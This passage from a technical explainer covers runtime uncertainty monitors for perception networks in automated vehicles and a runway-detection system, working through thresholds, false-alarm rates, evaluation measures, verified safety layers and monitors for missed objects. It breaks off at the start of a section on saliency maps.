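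They want developers to start with a more specific list of faults than most machine-learning papers use. A missed pedestrian and a missed bicycle would be separate entries, as would heading errors of up to 5 and up to 10 degrees. Each fault then needs a way to detect it and a reaction. The people who design the whole vehicle should define the reaction, because safety is a property of the vehicle and not of one network.

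### From a million scores to one

Pooling combines a frame's uncertainty scores into one number. Suppose the 2,000 pixels covering a pedestrian in a one-million-pixel image each have an uncertainty of 0.9, and the rest have 0.05. The average is 0.052, barely above the 0.050 of an empty road. The maximum is 0.9, but it would be high on almost every frame because a few pixels along kerbs and object edges are nearly always uncertain.

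One compromise is to divide the image into 100 tiles, average each tile and keep the highest average. If the pedestrian fits into one tile, that tile averages 0.22, more than four times the background. A monitor can also pool only over the stretch of road the car is about to use. With a list of boxes, engineers similarly choose between the average uncertainty and the highest. Under either rule, an object without a box contributes nothing to the score.

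### Smoothing over time

A reflection can raise the score for one frame and then vanish. A running average reduces the effect of such spikes:

new average = 0.1 × current score + 0.9 × old average

If the average is 0, a single frame with a score of 1 raises it only to 0.1. If the score stays at 1, the average passes 0.5 after seven frames. At 20 frames a second, that takes 0.35 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 5 metres. A smaller weight on the current score suppresses more noise but adds more delay.

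Alternatively, the monitor can give each one-second window a single score, which leaves far fewer chances for a false alarm. At 20 frames a second, a monitor that judges every frame makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% produces 720 false alarms an hour. With one-second windows, it makes 3,600 decisions an hour, and the same rate produces 36 false alarms. At a rate of 0.001% per window, the monitor raises one false alarm about every 28 hours.

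The 1% false-alarm rate has to apply to the window scores. Suppose a monitor instead raised an alarm whenever any of the 20 frames in a window exceeded a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate per frame. If the frames were independent, 18% of windows (1 − 0.99²⁰) would raise a false alarm, about 650 an hour. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the real rate would be lower, but engineers would have to measure it.

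### Setting a threshold from normal driving

Failures are rare, so engineers may have few examples of them to use in choosing a threshold. They can instead record scores during normal driving, fit a distribution to them and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of normal scores exceeds it.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use this procedure for a camera that helps find the runway during landing. They measure the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each training image, and fit each property with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. The monitor rejects a new image if any of the four values is extreme, for instance in the outermost 1% of its distribution. If each check rejects 1% of normal images, the four together can reject up to 4%.

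Setting a threshold for a very low false alarm rate requires extrapolation. At a rate of 0.001%, only about one window in 28 hours of normal driving should exceed the threshold, so its position depends largely on the curve fitted to the scores. For a bell curve, the threshold is 4.27 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores actually follow a Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, 0.12% of windows exceed that threshold, and the driver gets about four false alarms an hour instead of one in 28 hours.

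A threshold set this way controls false alarms but not missed failures. Aravantinos and Schlicht propose testing the thresholded score on labelled data and measuring the share of faults of each type that it detects, which the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 calls diagnostic coverage. They consider this more promising than validating the uncertainty itself, because it doesn't require settling what an uncertainty of 0.3 means in reality.

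### When failures are rare

Suppose one window in 100,000 precedes a failure, or about one window in every 28 hours of driving, and a monitor has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In 100,000 windows, the monitor raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so its precision is about 1%. The driver gets between three and four alarms an hour, nearly all of them false. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

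Many papers report the area under the ROC curve instead of choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

A monitor can have a high area under the ROC curve and still be unusable. Suppose the scores of harmless windows and of failures follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an area of 0.95.

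| False alarm rate per window | False alarms per hour | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 22% |
| 0.001% | 0.04 | 3% |

Most of the area under the ROC curve comes from false alarm rates that no driver would tolerate. Ferreira and colleagues prefer the area under the precision–recall curve when failures are much rarer than harmless cases. But that area depends on the share of failures in the test data, which may be far higher than on the road. Neither area reflects how early an alarm comes or how dangerous the failure is.

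### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that include the consequences of errors and alarms. They give each situation a safety value and a mission value, which describes the system's progress with its task. The measures are averages over all test cases:

- Safety gain is the safety value with the monitor minus the value without it.
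- Residual hazard is the safety value with perfect perception minus the value with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission value without the monitor minus the value with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor.

In an invented example, a monitor checks 20 frames, 4 of which contain an error. It flags 3 of the 4 errors and 2 of the 16 harmless frames. In the simplest version, each unflagged error has a hazard of 1 and each false alarm loses one unit of progress. The safety gain is 3/20 = 0.15, the residual hazard is 1/20 = 0.05 and the availability cost is 2/20 = 0.10.

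The result changes if the errors differ in severity. Suppose one is a missed pedestrian with a hazard of 1, and the other three are parked vans labelled as lorries, with a hazard of 0.1 each.

| What the monitor flags, besides two harmless frames | Recall | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three vans | 75% | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| The pedestrian | 25% | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
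| The three vans, and each false alarm adds a hazard of 0.2 | 75% | −0.005 | 0.070 | 0.10 |

The monitor with the lower recall removes more than three times as much hazard. In the last row, the car brakes sharply after each false alarm and endangers the traffic behind it, so driving without the monitor would be safer.

The values have to come from a safety analysis of the particular vehicle, and different values can change which monitor looks best. Guerin and colleagues also warn that a result holds only for the network and operating conditions tested. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) has since applied the three measures to a driving monitor, and Dario and colleagues have applied them to runway detection.

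### Choosing a reaction in time

How certain an alarm needs to be depends on the reaction it triggers. The rule Taylor and colleagues used to decide which boxes to keep also works here, provided the reaction prevents the failure's harm. If a failure is 10 times as harmful as needless hard braking, braking is worthwhile when the probability of a failure exceeds 9.1%. If it is 1,000 times as harmful as needlessly easing off the accelerator, easing off is worthwhile above 0.1%. An alarm with a precision of 1% would therefore justify easing off but not hard braking. Easing off prevents less harm than braking, but it gains time. If later frames confirm the danger, a car that has slowed from 50 to 40 km/h has a braking distance of about 9 metres instead of 14.

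The reaction also has to fit into the time left. In the opening example, a pedestrian stepped into the road 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the brakes had to act within 1.9 seconds. A one-second window would use more than half of that time. Ten dropout passes took 0.66 seconds on a data-centre chip in the segmentation study by Landgraf and colleagues, so the window and the passes together would leave about 0.2 seconds for everything else.

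A driver could not help in this case. Even one who took control 1.5 seconds after the alarm would be too late if the monitor had needed a second to raise it. Handing over to the driver suits hazards that develop slowly, such as thickening fog, provided the alarm comes early, unlike the last-moment alerts in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

Automatic braking is faster but can itself cause a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h brakes hard after a false alarm, and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later. The second car needs 42 metres more road to stop, so it hits the first car if the gap between them was 20 metres. If the first car instead decelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the gap shrinks by about a metre before the driver behind reacts.

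Stopping works better when there is little traffic behind the vehicle. Ferreira and colleagues describe a simulation of a taxiing aircraft in which a monitor that could trigger emergency braking prevented every case where the neural network would have steered the aircraft off the runway. An aircraft about to land cannot stop, so it needs another fallback, such as breaking off the approach.

For some faults, the system may be able to repair the output and continue. Ferreira and colleagues mention a backup sensor, a second look at higher resolution, and software that removes fog from an image. They also suggest replacing a doubtful "car" or "truck" with the broader label "vehicle". Switching to a simpler controller is the most common approach in principle, but it is hard to build one that can drive without the neural network whose output is in doubt.

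### Passing uncertainty to the planner

With a threshold of 0.80, scores of 0.79 and 0.81 lead to opposite decisions. The system can avoid this by passing the uncertainty to later components instead of raising an alarm. A tracker can give an uncertain measurement less weight, as in the Kalman filter example for openpilot, and a planner can leave more room around an object whose position is uncertain. This approach produces no alarms to count, so researchers have to evaluate it by comparing how the system drives with and without the uncertainty estimates.

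Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, do this with a camera-only system that represents the road as a grid seen from above.

1. For each grid cell and class, the network outputs an average logit and a standard deviation.
2. The software draws several random logits from this distribution, applies softmax to each set and averages the probabilities.
3. It adds up the probabilities of all drivable classes to get p, and calculates the entropy H of p in bits.
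4. It gives the cell a score of S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H.
5. It rates each candidate path by the lowest score along it and discards paths that cross non-drivable cells.

Suppose a cell can be only "road" or "pavement", and the logit for "road" is 3 higher. If that difference has no spread, p is 0.95 and S is 0.82. With a standard deviation of 3, p falls to about 0.80 and S to 0.58. This makes a path through the cell less attractive, but the planner can still choose it if the alternatives are worse.

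Because H depends only on p, the formula in step 4 never changes which of two cells scores higher. It only moves the scores of doubtful cells closer to 0.5. The learned spread affects the score in step 2. Ryu and colleagues interpret this spread as aleatoric uncertainty, so the score may stay high for a surface that the network has never seen.

NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives, combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort into an overall score. On a subset of difficult scenes, SUPER-AD scored 69.7, compared with 67.3 for the next best system, which also used lidar. On the full test set, it led the next best system by only 0.3 points.

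On the difficult scenes, the basic camera system scored 59.7. Adding the road map without uncertainty raised the score to 66.6, and adding the uncertainty raised it to 69.2, so the map itself accounted for most of the improvement. The full system did worse than the next best system on time to collision, 94.9 against 96.2. Other road users in the benchmark do not react to the car, so the test could not show, for instance, whether extra caution confuses the traffic behind.

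*UniUncer* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the planner uncertainty estimates for moving objects as well as the map. It uses a learned Laplace spread, like openpilot's, for points along lane lines and for the corners and centre of each road user's box. It also adds a gate, a set of learned weights between 0 and 1 that depend on the current uncertainty and control how much the planner relies on past information.

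They added these parts to an existing driving network and compared its planned paths with those of human drivers in nuScenes.

| Version | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.61 m | 0.08% |
| With map uncertainty | 0.61 m | 0.08% |
| With road-user uncertainty | 0.57 m | 0.11% |
| With both | 0.56 m | 0.09% |
| With both and the gate | 0.57 m | 0.07% |

Using only road-user uncertainty brought the planned paths closer to those of human drivers but increased collisions. As with openpilot's networks, a smaller path error did not mean better driving. The complete version reduced the collision rate by 0.01 percentage points (one fewer collision per 10,000 planned paths), which is too little to establish a safety benefit.

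Adding road-user uncertainty and the gate to another network raised its score from 25.9 to 28.7 on a difficult NAVSIM test with stricter scoring. The improvement came from artificially rendered scenes, while the score on the original scenes fell slightly. Gao and colleagues suggest that uncertainty helps when rendering errors disrupt the network's perception. The additions slowed the nuScenes system only from 6.6 to 6.1 frames a second, far less than an ensemble would.

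### Does the error matter to the planned path?

A car that fails to detect a parked vehicle far from its path may not need to react. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a network called SPARQ to distinguish such failures from those that need a reaction. Its inputs are the scene as the car perceives it, the planned path, and the position and speed of a possible missed object, as reported by a separate monitor. It then rates the path as safe, risky or safety-critical.

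Each training example began with a recorded traffic scene with a road user deleted. A planner chose paths through the edited scene, and a program then rated those paths with the road user restored. The network learned from these examples which missed objects make a path dangerous.

Worst-case methods assume that a missed vehicle could make any movement it is physically capable of. In a comparison with SPARQ, these methods had a recall of 92% to 99% for safety-critical paths, but a precision of only 23% to 35%. SPARQ had a recall of 92% and a precision of 72%. Worst-case methods can reject every available path, which leaves stopping as the only option. SPARQ can compare about 256 paths in 0.024 seconds and pick a safer one, such as a lane change.

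These figures depend on an ideal first monitor. In the test, SPARQ received the true position and speed of the deleted road user, but a real monitor would have to detect that something was missing and estimate where it was. Every test case also included a reported perception failure. Precision could be much lower in ordinary driving, where dangerous failures are rare and most reports might be false.

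### A verified layer beside the network

A monitor built on any of the methods above may catch 95% of failures in a test, but nobody can prove that it will catch the next one. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) objects that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but give no deterministic guarantee.

One approach is to tolerate errors in the neural network by running a simpler safety layer next to it. This layer uses lidar and conventional geometry to detect obstacles without identifying them. Its developers can prove that it detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, it would detect anything at least 0.6 metres tall at 40 metres. Engineers can use this limit to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop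 in time.

An earlier design, Perception Simplex, braked to a stop for any nearby obstacle the neural network had missed, even one in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the network's lane detection. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those farther away. The safety layer can also report the obstacle to the planner, so the car can steer around it instead of stopping.

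Bansal and colleagues tested the lane rule in a driving simulator, with ten runs per configuration.

| System | Collisions per run, missed obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, missed obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 1.0 | 100% |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 70% |

With either safety layer, the car never completed a route that had an obstacle in its own lane, because each run ended once the car stopped. In a separate simulation with a planner that could use the safety layer's reports, the car completed 29 of 39 such routes.

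Using a neural network's output in a verified layer normally defeats the purpose of verification. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the output comes from a function that neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition in their system. But the guarantee covers only failures of the obstacle detector. If lane detection fails at the same time, the new design is riskier than the old one.

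Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection have both failed. The lane error alone causes an accident with probability 0.2, and the missed obstacle would cause one with probability 0.5 if nothing intervened. The lane error also misleads the safety layer with probability 0.4. Under the paper's model, the risk of an accident is 0.2 with Perception Simplex, 0.36 with Synergistic Simplex and 0.6 with the neural network alone. Both functions use the same sensor data, so fog or glare could plausibly make them fail together.

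The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car, so it would not cover the pedestrian who steps off the kerb in the opening example. An uncertainty estimate could still make the car slow down then, but without a guarantee.

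## Do runtime monitors notice the objects that a detector missed?

Suppose three pedestrians are in front of a car, two on the pavement and one stepping out from behind a parked van. The detector correctly labels the two on the pavement as "person", with scores of 0.95 and 0.93, but outputs no box for the third. Any uncertainty calculated from the two boxes will be low, and it would be about as low if the third pedestrian did not exist, because without a box she has no score, variance or margin.

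Filtering a detector's boxes by uncertainty can remove false objects, but it cannot recover a person the detector missed. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024), for example, presents an algorithm that chooses the uncertainty thresholds at which a detector discards its own boxes. Dropout or an ensemble helps when some of the outputs include the person. If three passes out of ten contain a box for the person, a monitor can treat the box as a possible object. If all ten passes miss the person, the spread between them is zero, so it doesn't reveal the error.

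### Where a detector loses an object

A missing box does not always mean that the detector found nothing. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced missed objects through two common detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Both work in roughly the same way:

1. The first layers extract features from the image.
2. The detector places many candidate boxes.
3. It adjusts each box and scores it for every class. A box with no score above the cut-off counts as background.
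4. Where several boxes of one class overlap strongly, it keeps only the one with the highest score.

At a score cut-off of 0.3, Faster R-CNN missed 29% of the objects in COCO and RetinaNet missed 33%. The table shows where the misses arose.

| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box fitted the object | 20% | 6% |
| The adjustment moved a good box off the object | 3% | 0.1% |
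| The detector scored a good box as background | 58% | 78% |
| The detector gave a good box the wrong class | 12% | 10% |
| A badly placed box with a higher score displaced the good one | 7% | 7% |

So most missed objects had a well-placed box at some point, and the detector then discarded it. On images from robots exploring underground, the background error alone accounted for 83% to 95% of misses. Miller and colleagues suggest that a monitor could look for regions that Faster R-CNN rates in step 2 as likely to contain an object but that have no box at the end. *Capturing Object Detection Uncertainty in Multi-Layer Grid Maps* (2019) proposes a related next step, estimating the uncertainty of every candidate to get a probability that the detector has overlooked an object.

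Neither work tested its idea as an alarm, and the number of candidates is an obvious difficulty. RetinaNet considers about 163,000 candidates in a 640 by 480 pixel image, and nearly all of them are background. A rule that wrongly flagged one candidate in 10,000 would still raise about 16 false alarms per image.

### Uncertainty for every pixel

A segmentation network has an uncertainty value for every pixel, even where a detector would have no box. Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, used this to estimate how well such a network performs in operation, when there are no labels to check it against. They inserted dropout into an already trained network, ran each frame five times and counted the votes for each class at each pixel. If v_c is the share of passes that chose class c, and v_max is the largest share, the uncertainty of the pixel is

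u = 1 − exp(v_max) / Σ exp(v_c)

where the sum covers only classes with at least one vote. Five identical votes give 0, a split of four to one gives 0.35, and three to two gives 0.45. The average over all pixels is the uncertainty of the frame.

They trained the network only on daytime or only on clear-weather images from BDD10K, a set of labelled dashcam images, and tested it in other conditions. The rank correlation between uncertainty and true error was 0.77 at night, 0.71 in rain, 0.68 at dawn and 0.66 in snow, compared with 0.68 by day and 0.74 in clear weather for the networks trained on those conditions. The estimate therefore ranked frames about as well in conditions that the training data lacked as in familiar ones.

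Here the result came from the uncertainty estimate itself, though it is less clear that dropout was necessary. Vogt and colleagues compared dropout with ordinary confidence only on rotated handwritten digits. Confidence fell by 14% while the network's performance fell by more than 90%, so it is a poor measure of how far performance has dropped. But it still ranked the errors fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.84, compared with 0.93 for dropout.

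One pedestrian barely changes an uncertainty score averaged over a whole frame. Pooling only over the planned path would give her pixels more weight, but their uncertainty is zero if all five passes label her as part of the van.

To save computation, Vogt and colleagues also tried running one pass on each of several consecutive frames. With three frames at 30 frames a second, the average rose from 0.022 to 0.033, because the scene had moved between passes. With nine frames it reached 0.065, and at lower frame rates 0.118. The threshold for an alarm would therefore probably have to depend on the car's speed, or fast driving alone could set off the alarm.

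### Networks trained to predict misses

Another approach is to train a second network to recognise images in which the detector missed something. Keser and Knoll (2026) did this in *LFA* for vehicles and people in two driving datasets. They trained a detector, froze it, ran it on unseen images, and marked each image in which at least one labelled object had no matching box. They then trained the second network to predict these marks from the detector's internal activations, taken at four depths and averaged over the image. The second network also learned how much weight to give each depth.

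The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing. All three versions were trained on the same marks.

| Data and detector | Confidence scores only | Last layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

Four layers were always best, but on BDD100K, the larger and more varied dataset, the confidence scores came close. A missed object has no score, so the scores of the other objects must carry some information about the scene, for example that it is dark or crowded.

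Crowding alone could explain much of Keser and Knoll's results. If a detector misses each object with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, 5% of frames with one object and 64% of frames with 20 objects will contain a miss. A monitor that only estimated how crowded each frame was would rank these frames well without identifying any particular missed object. Keser and Knoll did not include a simple object count among their baselines, so we cannot tell from their results whether a monitor identified missed objects or only estimated crowding.

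The choice of threshold matters too. On BDD100K with Faster R-CNN, the second network flagged 97% of the frames with a miss. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, implies that about three alarms in ten were false. Its area under the curve was only 0.716, so it probably flagged a large share of the good frames as well, but the paper does not report that share. On KITTI with DETR, the four-layer version had a larger area under the curve than the last layer alone, but at its chosen threshold it overlooked 21% of the frames with a miss, compared with 6% for the last layer.

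### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, narrowed the task to noticing missed people. Their monitor compares the internal features of a detector, YOLOv8, with those that DINO, a separate general image model trained without labels, produces for the same image.

1. Small networks turn the detector's features and DINO's description of the image into two lists of 64 numbers each.
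2. The software calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Training pushes the cosine up for images in which the detector found every person and down for images in which it missed someone.
4. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if the cosine is below 0.843. This threshold rejects 5% of the validation images in which nobody was missed.

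They trained it on COCO photographs and tested it on other COCO photographs and on the unusual images of COCO-O. The table shows the share of people the detector found in the images that passed the check. KNN is a baseline that rejects images whose features are far from those of the training images.

| Test images | No monitor | KNN | Knowledge-guided monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
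| COCO-O, weather | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| COCO-O, cartoons | 13.2% | 14.3% | 19.3% |
| COCO-O, average of six styles | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

On familiar photographs, the monitor reduced the share of missed people in accepted images from 36% to 16%. KNN and two other detectors of unfamiliar inputs barely improved on having no monitor, because the object detector's routine misses occur in ordinary images. But most of the monitor's benefit disappears in new conditions. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of about 85% on both familiar and new images, but in its own results the average on new images was 34.2%.

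In the cartoons that passed the check, the detector still missed four people in five. The two networks evidently produced similar directions for many images that neither handled well. This also counts against one argument for the design. Zimmermann and colleagues expected a strange image to produce a low cosine and an alarm by default, because two unrelated directions in a 64-dimensional space are almost always close to a right angle.

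The cosine is a learned failure score, not an estimate of the detector's uncertainty. Replacing the angle with ordinary output layers lowered recall on COCO only from 84.5% to 83.7%, so the angle contributed little. A network that used DINO's features alone reached 69.1%. The gain seems to come mainly from combining DINO's features with the detector's and training on labelled misses. The monitor requires running DINO beside the detector, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay. They also did not compare the monitor with dropout, an ensemble or the detector's own scores.

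### Activations over time

If a detector loses a pedestrian who disappears behind a van, the earlier frames may still contain a trace of her. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests whether a sequence of frames reveals misses better than a single frame, using the lidar detector CenterPoint. For each channel in the detector's early layers, the monitor records the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network then processes these numbers for four frames covering 1.5 seconds.

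The test used nuScenes, with different scenes for training and testing. A frame counted as a failure if the detector missed a road user up to 50 metres ahead and within 5.5 metres to either side. This happened in 15% of the 6,019 test frames.

| Monitor | Area under the ROC curve | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score in the frame | 0.436 | 96% |
| Activations, one frame | 0.686 | 82% |
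| Activations, four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

The additional frames helped only slightly. At 95% recall, the best version would catch about 870 of the 918 failures and raise almost 3,900 false alarms. A flagged frame would have an 18% chance of containing a miss, compared with 15% for a random frame. At 50% recall, the false alarm rate falls to 24% and the share of alarms that are correct rises to 27%. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as an extra signal that takes little compute, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

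The confidence score did worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and the highest score in a frame usually rises with the number of objects. A monitor that treated high scores as a sign of safety would then be least likely to raise an alarm in the busiest scenes. Keser and Knoll's confidence baseline did better, perhaps because a trained network could learn which patterns of scores accompany misses.

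Yatbaz and colleagues also tested whether the monitor could predict failures in later frames. In a version with more layers, the area fell only from 0.692 for the current frame to 0.687 for a frame 1.5 seconds later. The test does not show how long before a miss begins the monitor can predict it, because a miss that has already begun may well last 1.5 seconds, and detecting it then also counts as predicting the later failure.

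### Another sensor, or an earlier frame

Comparing two sources of data can reveal a specific missing object without an uncertainty estimate. If the lidar returns a person-sized cluster of points in the car's lane and the camera network has no box there, one of them is wrong. Comparing consecutive frames provides a similar check. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves only 7.5 centimetres between frames at 20 frames a second, so if a tracker has followed her for ten frames and her box is gone in the eleventh, although nothing has passed in front of her, the detector has probably missed her. Miller and colleagues cite earlier monitors that check for such inconsistencies over time or between the two cameras of a stereo pair.

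A second sensor adds less when it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose a camera network misses 5% of pedestrians and a lidar network misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person in 0.5% of cases. But if half of the camera's misses are people mostly hidden behind parked cars, and the lidar misses all of those too, the joint rate is at least 2.5%. Comparison over time has a similar gap, since it can catch the loss of a pedestrian the detector was already tracking but not a pedestrian it has never found.

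Cost is another obstacle. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that adding sensors to a production car just for monitoring is not always cost-effective. A car that already has lidar can make the comparison more cheaply, and the verified safety layer of Bansal and colleagues uses lidar in much this way. A camera-only car can compare frames or the views from overlapping cameras, but glare or fog may affect all of them at once.

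### Checking the image itself

When a degraded image causes the miss, a monitor can look for the degradation and ignore the detector altogether. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to recognise twelve problems, including fog, glare, motion blur and dirt on the lens, and to rate the severity s of each from 0 to 1. A formula combines them into a health score:

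H = (1 − s₁)^a₁ × (1 − s₂)^a₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^a₁₂

Each exponent reflects how dangerous Aher judges that problem to be. An obstructed lens has an exponent of 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 lowers the score to 0.52. Image compression has an exponent of 0.76, so the same severity lowers the score to 0.76. The monitor warns when H falls below 0.8.

Aher artificially added each kind of degradation to images from KITTI, increased its severity in steps of 0.1, and noted when the monitor warned and when YOLOv8 failed, defined as a 20% drop in mAP. For the seven kinds that made the detector fail, the monitor warned an average of 0.47 severity units before the failure. For motion blur, the lead was 0.1. A monitor that measured distance from the features of clean images had an average lead of 0.19, and the detector's average confidence gave no early warning.

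These leads are measured in units of severity, not seconds. If fog thickened steadily from nothing to the maximum over ten minutes, its lead of 0.5 would equal five minutes, but if mud hit the lens between two frames, there would be no lead time.

A monitor that warns too readily can also have a long lead, and one that warned on every image would have the longest lead possible. For compression, the lead was 0.9, so the warning must have come at a severity of 0.1 or less, where the formula gives a health score of at least 0.92. The monitor therefore warned about images that were healthy by its own definition. Five kinds of degradation, including glare and defocus, never made the detector fail in the test, but the monitor warned about all five. Aher does not report how often the monitor warns about undamaged images.

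The network learned the paper's "uncertainty maps" from masks showing where the simulator had damaged the image, so they mark damage rather than uncertainty about what the image contains. The artificial test problems were also of the same twelve kinds as in training. On the real photographs of DAWN, Aher's network recognised fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84%, whereas Taylor and colleagues' estimators could not reliably identify fog there. That test did not measure whether the network's warnings coincided with missed objects.

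### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues combined several of these approaches in the runway study whose image checks appeared in the previous section. Their first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within the range for a normal approach. The second checks the brightness and other properties of the image. The third compares the detector's activations with the ranges they had for correct detections in training. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images with one runway each. The detector made an error in 20% of them, either missing the runway or producing a false or badly placed box.

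The results look different when compared with random rejection, which on average would catch a share of errors equal to the share of images it rejects.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and orientation | 23% | 21% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Activations | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 41% |

Only the activation monitor was clearly better than chance. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they discarded 41% of the images, and discarding that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use.

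They then added blur, fog, noise and other corruptions that were absent from training. The image monitor caught every error under medium and strong defocus blur, but only because it rejected every image. The activation monitor, the best of the three on ordinary images, did badly. Under the strongest noise, the detector failed on 82% of the images and the activation monitor caught about one failure in 17. This is probably because it uses the activations belonging to each predicted box. When noise makes the detector miss the runway entirely, there is no box to check, so the monitor, like a confidence score, cannot flag the miss.

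### Misses that leave little trace

None of these experiments let an alarm change how a vehicle moved, in simulation or on a road. They vary in what produced the alarm and in how much the test data differed from the training data.

| Study | Did uncertainty do the work? | Were the tested failures like those in training? | What was judged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogt and colleagues | Yes, dropout | No: night, dawn, rain and snow were new | Average error per frame |
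| Keser and Knoll | No, though confidence scores came close | Yes, same datasets | Any miss in a single frame |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | No, learned from labelled misses | Yes on COCO, no on COCO-O | Missed people in single images |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | No, activations | Yes, new scenes from the same dataset | Any miss in a frame, using four frames |
| Aher | No, learned from artificial damage | Mostly: same twelve kinds, plus some real weather | Detector's average accuracy at each severity |
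| Dario and colleagues | No uncertainty method tested | Partly: new runways, then new corruptions | Any error in a single image |

The monitors work best when a problem affects the whole scene. Darkness or heavy blur changes most of the pixels and activations and tends to make a detector miss many objects at once. The pedestrian behind the van is a much harder case. The image is sharp, the other two people have correct boxes, and she occupies a fraction of a percent of the frame, so she hardly affects an average over pixels or activations. If she has only just appeared, earlier frames do not help either. A second sensor might still detect her, unless the van also blocks its view of her.

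Objects outside the label list are even harder to notice for a monitor trained on labelled misses. If nobody labelled dogs in the training images, a frame in which the detector overlooks a dog counts as a success, and the monitor learns to treat similar frames as safe.

The learned predictors described here flag a frame or an image without locating the missed object. A correct alarm may therefore justify slowing down, but choosing a safer path with SPARQ requires the missed road user's position and speed. Of the approaches above, comparison with another sensor or with earlier frames is the most direct way to get both.

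## What does a saliency map show, and how is it computed?

The monitors described so far produce scores that should rise when an output is likely to be wrong. A saliency map instead shows how strongly each part of the input influenced the output, and a person or a program still has to interpret that pattern to judge whether the output is reliable.

### One map per output

A perception network has many outputs, and a saliency map is usually computed for only one of them. For the pedestrian in the opening example, an engineer could ask what raised the "person" score of her box, what kept its "bicycle" score low, or what determined the position of the box's left edge. Each question can produce a different map from the same frame.

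*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The map for the class "tiger cat" covers the cat, and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. In an example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a classifier gave a photograph of two birds a score of 100% for "bird" and, mistakenly, 39% for "person". The map for "person" showed that most of the evidence came from the bird on the left.

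The output can also be a number such as a steering angle, as in *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), a monitor for a simulated car. The paper calls its saliency maps "attention maps", but "attention" has a different, technical meaning in transformers, a type of network discussed below.

### Four pixels and three baselines

Suppose an image has only four pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the network's score is a weighted sum of those values. The pixel values are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and their weights are 4, 3, −2 and 1, so the score is 0 + 0.6 − 1 + 1 = 0.6.

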